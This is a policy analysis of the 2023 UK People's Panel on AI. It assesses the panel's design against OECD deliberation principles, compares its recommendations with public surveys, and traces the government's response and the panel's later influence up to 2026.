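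A view held by a quarter of the population would be missing from only about 4% of panels this size, so 11 people are enough to raise most of the worries that a large part of the public shares. But if a subject doesn't appear on the panel's lists, that is weak evidence that few people care about it.

Neither calculation fits the real panel exactly. The lottery's targets for age, sex and other traits made the group more representative of the country than a plain draw would have, but relying on volunteers made it less representative in ways that nobody can calculate. The members also influenced each other all week, as intended, so if all 11 agreed on something by the Friday, that was not the same as 11 strangers independently giving the same answer.

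### How the panel compares with the OECD's standards

Chwalisz's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* sets out 11 principles that the OECD developed after studying close to 300 deliberative processes. The principles are for public authorities that commission a panel, so a panel organised by a campaign group could not have met them all, but they are still a reasonable test of its design.

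Under the principles, a panel has no minimum size but should be a "microcosm of the general public", which is difficult to achieve with 11 people, however carefully the organisers choose them.

The panel came close to the length Chwalisz recommends, which is at least four full days in person, with breaks between meetings for people to learn and reflect on their own. The members spent four days in London, but they travelled on the first morning and presented their conclusions on the last afternoon. They had nearly a week to think between the Zoom call and the first London session, but after that they had only the nights between sessions.

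The organisers did well on several other points. They used professional facilitators and a mix of small groups and full sessions, named their funders, and published the recommendations with a recording and slides of the presentation. The OECD's privacy rule allows organisers to identify members after the process ends, if the members consent. Connected by Data waited until the last day to publish first names.

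The panel's purpose was less satisfactory. Chwalisz wants a clear task, linked to a defined public problem and phrased as a neutral question. The panel had four broad tasks covering all of AI, which probably explains why some of its recommendations are so general. If the organisers had asked whether lenders should have to tell applicants that an AI system had turned them down, members would have had to give an answer an official could use.

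The panel was furthest from the OECD's standards in its recruitment, its evidence, the independence of its organisers and its link to anyone with power.

### Recruitment from an opt-in list

Under the OECD's principles, everyone should have an equal opportunity to be selected, but only people on the Sortition Foundation's opt-in list could join this panel. People who sign up to such a list are probably more interested in public affairs than their neighbours, and more confident about speaking in a group. Targets for age or deprivation do not remove this bias, because the people selected to meet them also come from the list.

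Relying on volunteers matters most for the recommendations about public involvement, because people who think citizens' panels are a waste of time were unlikely to sign up. Chwalisz says organisers can balance attitudes as well as demographic traits. The panel's organisers could have asked the 490 or so volunteers how much say the public should have in technical decisions, and made sure to select some who were doubtful.

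Every recruitment method relies on volunteers, because nobody has to answer an invitation. The lottery also balanced the panel by familiarity with AI, so it was not made up only of technology enthusiasts. Drawing from an opt-in list makes this self-selection worse, which is a good reason to discount the panel's views somewhat but not to ignore them.

### A programme that the Fringe had largely set

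Chwalisz also says that members should hear a wide range of accurate evidence and question speakers, including some they have chosen themselves. The Fringe had invited most of the speakers this panel heard. When members decided on the Friday that they had wanted to hear more about weapons and climate, it was too late to call more speakers.

The organisers added sessions of their own, including the discussion with four experts and the conversations with scientists, and these may have had a slant too. AI Fringe describes a test for new technologies that Jack Stilgoe, one of the four experts, had proposed that August. He wanted people to ask whether a technology is good, whether they need it, who will benefit and who will bear the costs. Stilgoe also spoke at the Fringe's session on public voice, the day before the panel questioned the four experts. During that questioning, panel members asked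 whether the debate should start with what is good for society. They may have thought of this themselves or picked it up from him.

If the speakers influenced members' views, there would be nothing wrong with that, since people join a panel to learn. It is more important that members also hear the opposing case. Using the Fringe's programme helped with this, because its speakers included Nick Clegg of Meta and others from industry, whom a campaign group might not have chosen. The panel also had to attend the Fringe because its job included reviewing it. Members listed what they had wanted to hear more about, which suggests that they did not simply accept the agenda they were given, although people can only ask for more on subjects they already know about.

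### Organisers with a cause

Connected by Data helped to coordinate the open letter, which appeared the day before the London sessions began and demanded a "powerful say" for affected communities. Four days later, the panel that Connected by Data had convened recommended a central role for citizens in decisions, a continued national conversation, inclusive collaboration and a global body that included citizens. A sceptic could reasonably wonder whether the organisers had set up the panel to repeat their own views.

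The organisers said that the Sortition Foundation chose the members by lottery, Hopkins Van Mil ran the discussions, an advisory group oversaw the work and an independent evaluator observed it. These arrangements make crude manipulation unlikely. The panel's request for safeguards against AI weapons, which did not suit the letter's campaign, is further evidence that members spoke for themselves.

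But the safeguards were less independent than they sound. The OECD recommends that an oversight board include different viewpoints. The three advisory group members who spoke at the event described by Connected by Data all came from organisations involved in the project. A civil servant who thought public panels were a distraction would have added a useful opposing view.

The wording of the tasks is a greater concern than the choice of advisers. According to Tennison and Davies, one of the four tasks was "envisioning how people might be involved in decision making about AI in the future". This presupposes that the public should be involved. Members were free to object, but most people given a task like that will do it. The recommendations on public involvement are therefore weaker evidence than those on retraining or transparency, which the tasks did not suggest.

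Some of the organisers' opinions also appear alongside the members'. The panel's chapter in the AI Fringe report, which Connected by Data edited, argues that the test of government policy should be whether AI "delivers public good against clear public priorities", rather than whether it prevented the worst harms. The seven recommendations contain no such test. The test resembles members' comments about starting with society's needs, but playing down the worst harms fits badly with their wish for protection against weapons. The recommendations and direct quotations are therefore more reliable evidence of what the panel thought.

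The same chapter says that "no one group can speak for the entire public" and that members did not agree on everything. This correctly answers anyone who claims the panel spoke for the nation. But the organisers did not always keep to this position, since they also called the members "representative".

### No authority had to answer

The OECD says that a panel should have some influence on public decisions, and that the authority commissioning it should publicly promise to respond to its recommendations or act on them. No authority commissioned the People's Panel, so none had made this promise.

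This arrangement gave the panel some freedom, because a department that pays for a citizens' panel usually chooses the question. DSIT would probably not have asked members of the public what its own summit had neglected. The lack of a promise is also not evidence against the members' reasoning, which might be excellent even if every minister ignored it.

The panel's task may have been too easy. A panel that advises a department with a fixed budget has to decide what to give up, but this one could ask for education across society, a retraining fund and a global governing body without ranking them or saying how to pay for them. One member did ask where the money for teachers would come from. If a minister had been waiting for the answer, the group might have had to discuss it at length.

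### The claims about speed and cost

Connected by Data argued that the panel's results "prove" that the public can understand AI quickly, for relatively little cost and with meaningful outcomes. Its evidence was that organisers had set up the panel in six weeks and that members could offer informed views after about six hours of discussion.

This one panel is enough to refute the claim that public deliberation always takes too long, so ministers who want citizens' advice before a summit can no longer say that six weeks is too short to arrange it. But it does not show that a quick panel's judgements are as good as a slow one's. Testing that would require giving similar groups different amounts of time and comparing the results.

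The opt-in list and the borrowed programme also saved some time, but both were weaknesses in the design. Henrietta Hopkins's claim to have kept to the principles of deliberation may be true of the discussions she led, but the recruitment fell short of the OECD's standard.

The claim about what members learned is plausible but hard to measure. AI Fringe describes people who knew little about AI at the start of the week and were adding insights to the debate by the end. That is certainly true of some members, such as Margaret Colling, but Davies records that others already felt confident explaining AI. A short test before and after the week would have shown how much each member learned.

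Connected by Data acknowledges that such a review "isn't free" and calls it a small part of the total cost of an event, without giving a sum. That comparison works only if somebody else is already paying for a conference. A council that wanted residents' advice on AI in social care would have to find its own speakers and rooms, so the review would probably cost it more.

### What large surveys found

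*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 people across the UK in late 2024. DSIT (2026) surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), by the Policy Institute at King's College London, includes a poll of 2,000 people from April 2026. The formula used above gives margins of error of about 1.7, 0.6 and 2.2 points respectively, although weighting makes the true margins somewhat larger.

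| Subject | The panel | Survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety law | Binding rules with penalties | 80% agree that legislation is needed to make AI safer (DSIT) |
| Transparency | Openness at all times | 78% agree that legislation is needed to improve transparency about how AI is developed (DSIT) |
| Retraining | A fund that employers pay into | 53% would tax firms that replace workers with AI, 21% would not (The Policy Institute at King's College London) |
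| Human contact | No replacing people where human contact is best | 82% worry that robotic carers would deprive patients of it (Ada Lovelace Institute) |
| Public voice | Citizens at the heart of decisions | 50% do not feel represented in decisions about AI, 27% do (Ada Lovelace Institute) |
| Environment | A more meaningful focus on climate | 26% worry about the energy use of large language models (Ada Lovelace Institute) |

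The agreement is clearest on regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if it were governed by laws and regulations. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, had put the figure at 62% in November 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT. The two samples differ a little, so the rise is only indicative. In more recent polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*.

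The Ada Lovelace Institute is not neutral. The institute's Imogen Parker has used its research to argue for stricter controls, for example in *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025). But DSIT's results point the same way, and the government had no obvious reason to want them, because it had been moving towards lighter regulation. The panel's demand for binding law evidently did not come from its organisers.

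The public may be more defensive about jobs than the panel was. In the DSIT survey, 71% agreed that legislation was needed to prevent AI from replacing jobs. The panel seems to have accepted that some jobs would go, and asked for help in moving people to new ones. The poll by The Policy Institute at King's College London is closer to the panel's proposal, though its question covered only firms that replace workers with AI. Even employers favoured the retraining tax, but only by 49% to 43%.

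The results on public involvement are less favourable to the panel. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked who should be most responsible for making sure AI is used safely, only 30% of people in England chose an oversight committee that involved citizens. Across the UK, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing AI. However, in a different Ada Lovelace Institute survey from 2025, 60% of UK adults did not think they had meaningful input into government decisions about AI, according to the University of Edinburgh School of Informatics' *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*.

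People could choose more than one answer, and someone who prefers a regulator might still want it to consult the public. Even so, the panel differed most from the public on the subject where its recruitment and tasks were most likely to have influenced it. A more favourable explanation is that members came to value public participation by trying it. This has some support from Northern Ireland, where 48% chose the committee with citizens. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that people there may be more familiar with citizens' assemblies, or less trusting of the alternatives. But only 156 respondents lived in Northern Ireland, and nobody tested whether familiarity was the cause.

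Climate is another difference. Of the eight concerns about large language models that people could select, harm to the environment was chosen least often. Panel members wanted to know how AI could help as well as how much energy it uses, but a few committed people can easily put a subject on the agenda of a group of 11.

The surveys also help to test the organisers' claim that learning about AI makes people more hopeful. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about eight technologies and found that, for most of them, people who had heard of a technology were more likely to think its benefits outweighed the concerns. The exceptions were facial recognition in policing and general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, which panel members had spent a morning trying. The pattern might only mean that people who like technology read more about it. People with degrees were more sceptical than others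 about most of the technologies. Members may well have become more hopeful during the week, but it would be unwise to expect the same of the whole country.

Surveys do not show whether the panel gave too little attention to loss of control. According to YouGov (2023), only 5% of Britons in 2016 named robots or AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, and that share rose suddenly by 10 points in the year of the summit. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. That question is broad enough that people could answer yes because they worried about terrorists using chatbots or about machines escaping human control.

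### What the surveys cannot test

People can answer only the survey questions that its designers thought to ask. The eight technologies in the Ada Lovelace Institute survey range from cancer screening to driverless cars, but they do not include the social media feeds that panel members kept returning to. The surveys also have no questions about a flight recorder for AI models or a standing panel of citizens. Members came up with those ideas by talking to each other, and a pollster could now find out how popular they are.

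A large survey can also hide differences that matter, unless its designers look for them. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 39% of the public were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. To compare these groups, the researchers had to recruit extra people from them, and they still reached only 198 Black respondents. A panel of 11 cannot make such comparisons, but a member who has been wrongly stopped by the police can tell the other ten what it was like, which may change their minds in a way that a percentage would not.

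Most importantly, a survey of people who have not studied a question cannot show what they would think if they had. When The Policy Institute at King's College London asked the public about the retraining tax, 26% said they did not know. Some might support it after hearing from workers who had lost their jobs, and others might oppose it after hearing from small employers. Giving the same evidence to several separate panels of 11 would show whether they tended to reach the same conclusion. The People's Panel was a single group, so nobody knows whether another 11 people would have made the same seven recommendations.

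## How did ministers and officials respond?

The government does not appear to have formally replied to the panel's seven recommendations. When ministers talked about public involvement in the months around the summit, they mostly argued that they were already doing it. They pointed to a long list of meetings, mostly with organisations, and to research into public attitudes. By February 2024, when DSIT set out its plans for regulating AI, it had not committed to a citizens' assembly, a standing panel or anything similar.

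### Ministers' answers before the summit

On 12 June 2023, five days after Sunak announced the summit, a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would ensure that civil society, academia and people who had experienced "algorithmic harm" (harm from automated decisions) were appropriately represented there. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Camrose (2023) replied that academic and civil society organisations had shown interest and that the government was exploring how to represent "these groups and others". He did not mention people harmed by algorithms, who presumably came under "others". The final guest list included groups that study or campaign against such harm but had no places for people who had experienced it.

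DSIT gave an MP a similarly general answer, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces. The department said it looked forward to welcoming civil society to Bletchley Park, along with leading AI nations, companies and researchers. It mentioned citizens only as people who would benefit from AI.

In October, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, asked a more specific question. He wanted to know how the government planned to encourage public participation in questions about AI, what role citizens' assemblies might play, and how the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a unit within DSIT, would be involved. Camrose's reply, also headed *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), came on 26 October, the day after the panel's first Zoom call. He listed:

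- an open survey for the 2021 National AI Strategy, with over 400 responses, and contact with more than 250 organisations;
- a consultation on the AI regulation white paper, which drew over 400 individuals and organisations, plus roundtables and workshops with companies, regulators, trade unions, charities and others;
- the four official pre-summit events and the online question sessions;
- CDEI's annual survey, focus groups and "deliberative dialogues" with members of the public.

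Camrose did not mention citizens' assemblies. The answer also seems hasty, since it places the online sessions on "X and twitter", which are the same site, when one of the sessions was on LinkedIn.

CDEI's research was the nearest the government came to something like the panel, and it began well before the panel existed. CDEI wanted to know what the public expected of AI governance while officials were preparing the white paper, so BritainThinks explored people's views on transparency, fairness and accountability and tested five uses of AI against those principles (*AI Governance*, 2022). In research like this, officials set the questions and decide what to do with the results, whereas the panel could choose its own subjects within its broad tasks and presented its conclusions in public on the day it reached them.

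Holmes was not satisfied. In *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*, published in City AM the week of the summit, he pointed out that the online question sessions were the only part of the pre-summit programme open to the public. He wanted ministers to experiment with citizens' assemblies and with Polis, an online system in which people vote on one another's short statements and software looks for points of agreement. Taiwan consulted people this way in 2015 when deciding how to regulate Uber, and adopted recommendations from both the public and the taxi unions.

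Polis can include far more people than a panel of 11, but its participants select themselves and rarely get to question an expert or discuss a problem for days. Holmes did not mention the People's Panel, although it was meeting that week and doing on a small scale much of what he was asking for.

### Consulting stakeholders and involving the public

On 31 October, the day panel members travelled to London, DSIT published a summary of its preparations for the summit. The UK Government counted 24 events, most with a minister present. Besides the four official partners, it had worked with the British Standards Institution and the Founders Forum, a network for technology entrepreneurs, and had met chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. DSIT called this an "ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue".

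The programme was broad, but most participants were stakeholders, the government's word for people with a recognised interest in a policy, usually through the organisation they work for. Some of it was closed to the public. The British Academy describes the official event on AI for the public good that it co-hosted on 12 October as "a private roundtable".

If ministers were considering letting exam boards use AI to mark papers, a stakeholder meeting would probably include the exam boards, software companies, teaching unions and perhaps a parents' charity. They would know how marking works and where the software might fail, but each would have a position to defend. A citizens' panel would hear their evidence and decide whether faster marking was worth the occasional mistake that nobody could explain. A sensible government would want both, because the panel would need help to find the software's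 faults, and the stakeholders would not be there to weigh their own interests against everyone else's.

An open consultation does not involve the public in this sense either, even though anyone may reply. The white paper consultation had 33 questions, including whether regulators should have a legal duty to pay regard to the government's AI principles. Few people without a professional interest would take the time to answer them. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) reports 359 written submissions after officials had removed duplicates and blanks. Only 63 came from individuals not representing an organisation, and 28 from charities and similar groups. The largest category, with 132, combined businesses, trade associations and trade unions. DSIT warned that the sample might not represent public opinion.

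In its reply to that consultation, Connected by Data had argued that the public would benefit from AI only if a wide range of people helped to design the rules and put them into practice. This was close to what the panel later recommended, but the reply was one of hundreds that DSIT received.

The timing also limited what the pre-summit meetings could achieve, because the government had chosen the summit's subject before most participants had a say. Camrose had told Holmes that the meetings helped to shape the summit's focus, but the government published its five objectives on 4 September and the first official event took place on 11 October. DSIT's summary confirms that the department was welcoming people's views after it had set the objectives. Participants could still affect how the summit treated its subject, and critics did persuade officials to discuss misinformation.

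### The argument about public trust

The panel's organisers objected to one sentence in the same summary, which recommends more government communication about AI's benefits to address "public scepticism and fears". Davies said this treated distrust as something a campaign could fix, and thought building trust "needs an open conversation".

Davies was partly unfair. The department had warned that the summary was neither government policy nor a consensus, and that a view might come from a single participant who had offered no evidence. Other passages in the document are much closer to his position. Participants had suggested that citizen engagement was central to finding out how AI affects society, that the government needed to hear public views when responding to recent advances, and that uses of AI for social good should reflect public opinion.

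But officials attributed most of the opinions around the disputed sentence to "some contributors" or "some attendees" and left the sentence itself unattributed, so a reader could easily take it for the department's own view. The document's closing section on next steps covers the summit, the government's AI researchers and the new AI Safety Institute, but does not follow up on the calls for citizen engagement.

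Like officials, industry contributors in the AI Fringe report hoped that better publicity would help. They wanted the government to build trust by showing how AI had improved public services and saved taxpayers money. They also wanted it to create ways for more people to take part in AI and scrutinise it.

Davies separated conversation from education too sharply, since the panel later asked for awareness-raising. A better argument for his position is that distrust is sometimes justified. If people dislike a facial recognition system because it keeps mistaking them for someone else, they don't need to hear more about its successes, but an official who talked to them might learn that the system needed fixing.

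### What the summit's records say about citizens

The panel's one documented meeting with the government was on 2 November, when members questioned Katie Arthur of DSIT and three other experts. Connected by Data names Arthur in its bulletin but does not report what she said. She could not respond to the panel's recommendations because it had not yet written them, and an official in her position could explain government policy but not change it.

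At Bletchley Park the day before, two of the eight roundtables had supported public involvement. According to the UK Government, Marietje Schaake's group wanted governments to include a wide cross section of citizens, for example on advisory boards, "in addition to technical experts, civil society and others". The group therefore distinguished citizens from civil society organisations, which ministers had rarely done when listing the groups they engaged with.

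The published wording leaves out random selection, which Schaake had reportedly highlighted at the summit, so a government could comply with the wording by appointing a few confident volunteers whom officials already knew.

The other call came from the roundtable on science, chaired by Dame Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser. After warning against the concentration of power seen with the internet, the group concluded that "we need to hear from the public". It wanted to amplify many voices but did not suggest how.

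Britain published these chairs' summaries as chair of the summit and "not as a UK government policy document", according to their text, although the government's website files them under "policy paper". Campaigners can fairly quote them to show that some of the summit's guests wanted citizens involved, but ministers had made no promise that they could be accused of breaking.

The second day's summaries contain no similar call. UK ministers chaired all three roundtables that the UK Government summarised. Participants wanted the public to have better skills and to be reassured that organisations were using AI ethically, and they wanted academia and civil society to take part, but they did not ask for citizens to share in decisions. This may reflect the ministers' priorities, but the roundtables were also about cooperation between countries, which was less likely to lead to talk of advisory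 boards than Schaake's discussion of AI's effects on society.

### Reactions at the panel's presentation

The warmest response came from industry. Antony Walker of techUK told members that the debate had included plenty of technologists, business leaders, politicians and academics, but "we haven't heard enough from the people" (quoted at length in Davies). The admission was significant because techUK had co-hosted one of the events that DSIT counted as part of its inclusive public dialogue.

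Walker thought some of the recommendations were already part of the debate, and that the call to involve people was the crucial one. In the remarks Davies quotes, Walker did not promise to support any particular recommendation. But his organisation gave two panel members, Sharif and Janet, a place in the opening session of its Digital Ethics Summit that December. Davies does not quote anyone else who responded, such as the attendees from Google and Mozilla.

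Two weeks later, Davies knew of only one outside reference to the panel, in the environmental charity Global Action Plan's account of its event on AI and climate change. He asked readers to tell him of any others. He reported no reply from the government, although a reply within two weeks would have been quick for a department that had just hosted an international summit.

### The statement of 9 November

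Six days after the presentation, DSIT gave Parliament its official account of the summit, repeating its claim of an "inclusive public dialogue" beforehand. According to the text published by UK Parliament, the discussions had let a range of voices help shape "key policy decisions". Elsewhere, however, the government described gathering feedback from "hundreds of UK stakeholders" and promised to continue the conversation with "key stakeholders". It seems to have used "public" and "stakeholders" for much the same people.

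The statement does not mention the panel, though the panel would have been better evidence of a public dialogue than anything ministers cited, and one of their own officials had met it a week earlier. Ministers reporting on an international summit had no duty to list a small project by a campaign group, particularly a group that had helped to organise a letter against them.

### The white paper reply

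The government published its reply to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024, after promising it by the end of 2023. The white paper, published in March 2023, had proposed that existing regulators apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and seek redress. The reply summarised people's views on this plan and set out the next steps.

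DSIT does not mention the People's Panel in the document. The consultation closed on 21 June, more than four months before the panel met, which would be a reasonable excuse if officials had used only evidence from before the deadline. But they said they had also drawn on the summit and the events leading up to it.

Ministers and officials had also heard some similar views already. During the consultation, DSIT held 19 roundtables with 278 people. One was about AI's impact on marginalised communities, another was about public trust, and Camrose chaired a "citizens roundtable" during London Tech Week. In the discussions on public trust and the impact on citizens, participants asked for more education about AI, explanations that different groups could understand, and an ombudsman to help people with complaints. DSIT does not explain how it chose the citizens who met Camrose or what they specifically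 told him, so that meeting is hard to compare with the panel.

The reply did cover several of the panel's subjects, though it was not written as an answer to the panel:

| The panel's request | DSIT's position in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| A global governing body | Work through existing bodies such as the UN, G7 and OECD, and hold more summits |
| Citizens at the heart of UK decisions | Regular research into public attitudes |
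| Awareness across society | Guidance on the AI skills people need, from "AI citizens" to professionals |
| Help with retraining | Existing schemes such as apprenticeships and Skills Bootcamps |
| A national conversation, keeping the panel | No equivalent |
| A shared vision of life with AI | No equivalent exercise with the public |
| Transparency at all times | Government departments must publish details of algorithms they use in decisions |
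| Binding laws with penalties | Possible binding rules for developers of the most capable models, at a later date |

Government policy most closely matched the panel's recommendations on transparency. DSIT had a standard form on which public bodies could explain how and why they were using an algorithm, and it now required all government departments to complete it. The form describes what a system is for, whereas the panel's flight recorder would help investigators discover why a system had gone wrong. The requirement also did not apply to companies, although officials were considering whether to make developers of the most capable models disclose information such as their training data.

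The department had moved some way towards the panel's position on binding law. It accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but it wanted to understand the risks better before legislating. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) credited the government with strengthening its initially light-touch approach and acknowledging that AI was already causing harm in everyday life.

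The AI Fringe partners were also encouraged to see bias, privacy and skills in the reply, since speakers had raised all three at the Fringe. This overlap is poor evidence that the Fringe or the panel influenced the government. Fairness had been one of the five principles since March, and people had raised the same issues in a consultation that ended before anyone had thought of the panel.

DSIT's plans for involving the public were limited. It promised to develop its rules for the most capable models with industry, academia, civil society "and the wider public". But under its detailed plans for that work, experts and international partners would help officials to produce a series of "expert discussion papers". The actions listed for 2024 did not include a citizens' panel or any other way for the public to deliberate on the rules. DSIT intended its new team assessing AI risks across the economy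 to use expertise from government, industry and academia. Civil society contributors to the AI Fringe report had said the public should take part in that team's work, in DSIT's policymaking and in the AI Safety Institute.

Some of the questions DSIT wanted to answer called for specialists, such as whether the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to how dangerous it might be. A citizens' panel would have little to add to that. Others depended much more on values, such as when it might be necessary to pause a model's development, and whether companies should have to consider risks to society or humanity at large. Experts can estimate the danger of continuing and what would be lost by stopping, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger the rest of the country should accept. The panel would have been well suited to a question like that.

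DSIT also renamed CDEI, which Camrose had presented to Holmes as a channel for engaging with the public. Its new name, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, was meant to reflect its work helping organisations adopt AI responsibly. The unit kept its public research team, and DSIT said it used the team's findings to align regulation with public values as well as to build trust. But the new name fits Davies's suspicion that officials cared about public opinion mainly because it affected how quickly people would adopt AI.

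In her foreword to the reply, Michelle Donelan expressed an interest in using AI to improve "democratic deliberation and consensus", whereas the panel had wanted deliberation to improve decisions about AI. DSIT and the panel had at least stayed in contact, since both are listed as affiliations on *Nothing About Us Without Us*, a presentation about public inclusion for the AI UK conference in March 2024.

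## What happened to the panel and its proposals after 2023?

The panel seems to have stopped meeting in spring 2024, although some members have continued to speak and campaign about AI. Nobody appears to have run another deliberative review at a major AI event, and the UK still has no standing citizens' panel on AI. The panel's influence is easiest to trace in later public engagement projects, several of which involved the same people.

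### The members after the summit

Within two weeks of the presentation, most members had agreed to stay involved, according to Davies. In December 2023, Janet and Sharif presented the recommendations at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit and discussed public involvement with techUK's Sue Daley. In January, Janet spoke at a regional conference on AI in education at Truro High School, and several members joined a workshop on how communities could influence the technology that schools adopt.

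The organisers had not planned the monthly Zoom meetings, but members were so keen to continue that Connected by Data agreed to support the meetings until the end of March 2024. Members compared how far new AI developments had reached the places where they lived. They also considered whether to look for more chances to speak publicly or to bring in new people through further dialogues.

Connected by Data asked for a sponsor to keep the panel going, but none seems to have come forward. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* describes what individual members have done since, but mentions no further meetings of the panel. The organisers therefore probably kept the panel going, as recommended, for about five months by donating their time.

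### Public Voices in AI and the bus-stop comics

Public Voices in AI was a year-long research project on giving the public more say in how AI is developed and governed. Its team had seen the 2023 panel and hired Connected by Data to run a People's Advisory Panel, which began work in 2024. Two first names from the 2023 panel, Margaret and Sharif, also appear among the new panel's members.

Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* describes this as a group of six people from across the UK. The organisers invited applications from people who had already taken part in public engagement on AI, then chose members from different places and backgrounds without using a lottery. The group's job was to advise researchers rather than to make recommendations to governments.

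The group met six times between July 2024 and February 2025. In November 2024, DSIT officials asked for its views on early designs for the Digital Centre of Government, a project to modernise public services. This contact with the department was more useful than the 2023 panel's, because the officials could still change their designs.

The 2023 panel and the later group of six are easy to confuse. In *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions*, University of Sheffield researcher Susan Oman thanks the "People's Panel in AI" for its help with the project's review of 320 pieces of evidence on public attitudes. Oman almost certainly means the group of six, which discussed the review at two of its meetings. The 2023 panel contributed only indirectly, by inspiring the group and probably supplying two of its members.

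The main finding of the review by Oman and her colleague Sara Cannizzaro was that researchers who were positive about AI tended to report that the public was positive too, while critics tended to report that it was worried. The views of people who organise public panels may likewise affect what they report, and this doubt applies to Connected by Data and the People's Panel.

On the group's advice, the researchers turned their findings into a webtoon, a comic read by scrolling on a phone. Margaret Colling, the panel member from the tearoom, liked it so much that she began promoting comics as a way to teach people about AI. This led to Let's Talk AI, an awareness campaign that Oman leads, which began in April 2026. To plan it, Oman's team held workshops in Plymouth, Sheffield and the Morecambe Bay area, according to the University of Sheffield's *Let's Talk AI launches*. The first three comics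 cover AI in the media, in everyday life and in schools.

Colling, a retired librarian, suggested putting the comics on bus stops, where they would reach people who never go to conferences or webinars. The University of Sheffield quotes her as wanting them "up and down the country", but the pilot covers three places. A research council paid for the pilot, and Oman is still asking the government to back a national version.

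This is the best-documented case of the panel's influence. After the panel, Colling shaped a campaign that resembles its recommendation on awareness. Oman sees "a clear line of impact" from the panel to the campaign. She and Connected by Data are partners, so both have some reason to emphasise the connection, but Colling's part in the campaign is hard to dispute.

### The end of Connected by Data

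Connected by Data will close in 2027. *Why we’re winding up in 2027* (Tennison, 2026) explains that the founder always intended the group to last three to five years. She expected the problem she had identified in 2021 to be out of date by 2026, and she thought a fixed end would encourage the group to share its work rather than compete for money and credit.

Some funders rejected the organisation's applications because, under the plan, it would not be there to build on the results. It has also stopped its regular meetings for people who run public engagement on data and AI, which began in July 2024. Freeguard (2026), in *Data and AI public engagement*, announced the last one for 11 March 2026.

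Tennison is exploring whether the legal entity could survive in another form, for example as a host for joint projects. Otherwise the panel's proposals will lose the organisation that has done most to promote them.

### A deliberative review at every event

In early 2024, Connected by Data asked the organisers of summits and conferences to run deliberative reviews alongside their events. It proposed that sponsors set aside money for the reviews and work with independent facilitators, and that policymakers use the results in their decisions.

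This proposal was more modest than the panel's request that citizens work with government on the decisions themselves. At its event that March, Connected by Data conceded that such reviews might not make members of the public "decision makers", although they would give them a way to influence policymakers.

By September 2024, the idea had changed. Davies, in *OpenGovHub discussion*, lists five options for involving citizens around the world in AI governance:

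1. deliberative reviews that contribute to summits or scientific reports;
2. a global assembly chosen by lottery, with local assemblies that organise themselves;
3. local dialogues that follow a common framework;
4. online platforms for discussion among large numbers of people;
5. an expert body that pays existing citizens' assemblies and similar groups to discuss AI.

Under the first option, regional panels would meet before the event and might send delegates to it. This would correct a weakness of the 2023 panel, which studied the summit's results too late to change them. A panel that met a month earlier could have asked for a session on social media.

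No major AI event seems to have adopted either version. In July 2026, Davies listed the projects behind his latest campaign in notes published by Connected by Data (2026). The People's Panel was the only deliberative review among them. Davies would probably have known of any other and had good reason to mention it.

The panel's closest successor was a project on AI in schools. In autumn 2025, more than 1,000 students in 23 schools and other settings discussed how education should use generative AI, which produces text and images. They voted on statements and made creative work about their views. Connected by Data designed a "Workshop in a Box" so that teachers could run the sessions, and the Department for Education paid part of the cost. The department's *Generative AI in Education* (2026) records a contract for the materials worth £20,000 before VAT.

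The results contributed to the department's safety standards for AI products in schools, which it launched at an international summit on AI in education in January 2026. Fay Skevington, a department official, said in Connected by Data's annual report that the students' views "directly informed" the standards. Neither she nor the organisers identify a rule that changed as a result.

The students met before the summit and did not judge what its speakers said, so the project was not a deliberative review. They also were not selected by lottery. But they had an advantage over the 2023 panel, because a government department was writing standards on the subject and had asked for their opinions. Connected by Data concluded from its work that year that deliberation is most effective when it deals with a specific issue or tool, whereas the panel's tasks had been broad.

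### How the summits choose their guests

The government that hosts an AI summit largely decides who attends. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a small meeting can reach agreements more easily, but the people left out may not accept that it had the right to make them.

South Korea and the UK jointly organised a smaller summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 50 governments and organisations, compared with 120 at Bletchley Park. The number of academic and civil society bodies fell from 46 to nine, a steeper drop than for companies and their associations, which fell from 40 to 18.

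The nine included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute, but not the AI Now Institute or the Algorithmic Justice League. There were still no trade unions, and members of the public had no places. Velasco and colleagues count the same 28 participants at Seoul as at Bletchley Park, but the official list has only 20 governments and the European Commission.

The Seoul summit's main result was a set of voluntary safety commitments by AI companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. This supports Clifford's argument that a small meeting can get companies to agree to something, but it does not explain why civil society had to lose so many more places than industry.

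The memo sets out four ways to choose participants in future:

- The host decides, perhaps after consulting the previous and next hosts.
- A fixed group of countries qualifies by meeting agreed criteria.
- A permanent core group attends, along with guests whom the host selects.
- Every country may attend.

All four options concern countries. Even "universal participation" means opening the summit to every government rather than to ordinary people.

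Velasco and colleagues recommend two tracks. The first would cover the governance of the most advanced AI, and they suggest 16 possible members, including the United States, China and the EU. Leading AI companies would take part, perhaps as observers. The second would discuss how AI could serve the public interest, with a wider range of countries and voices.

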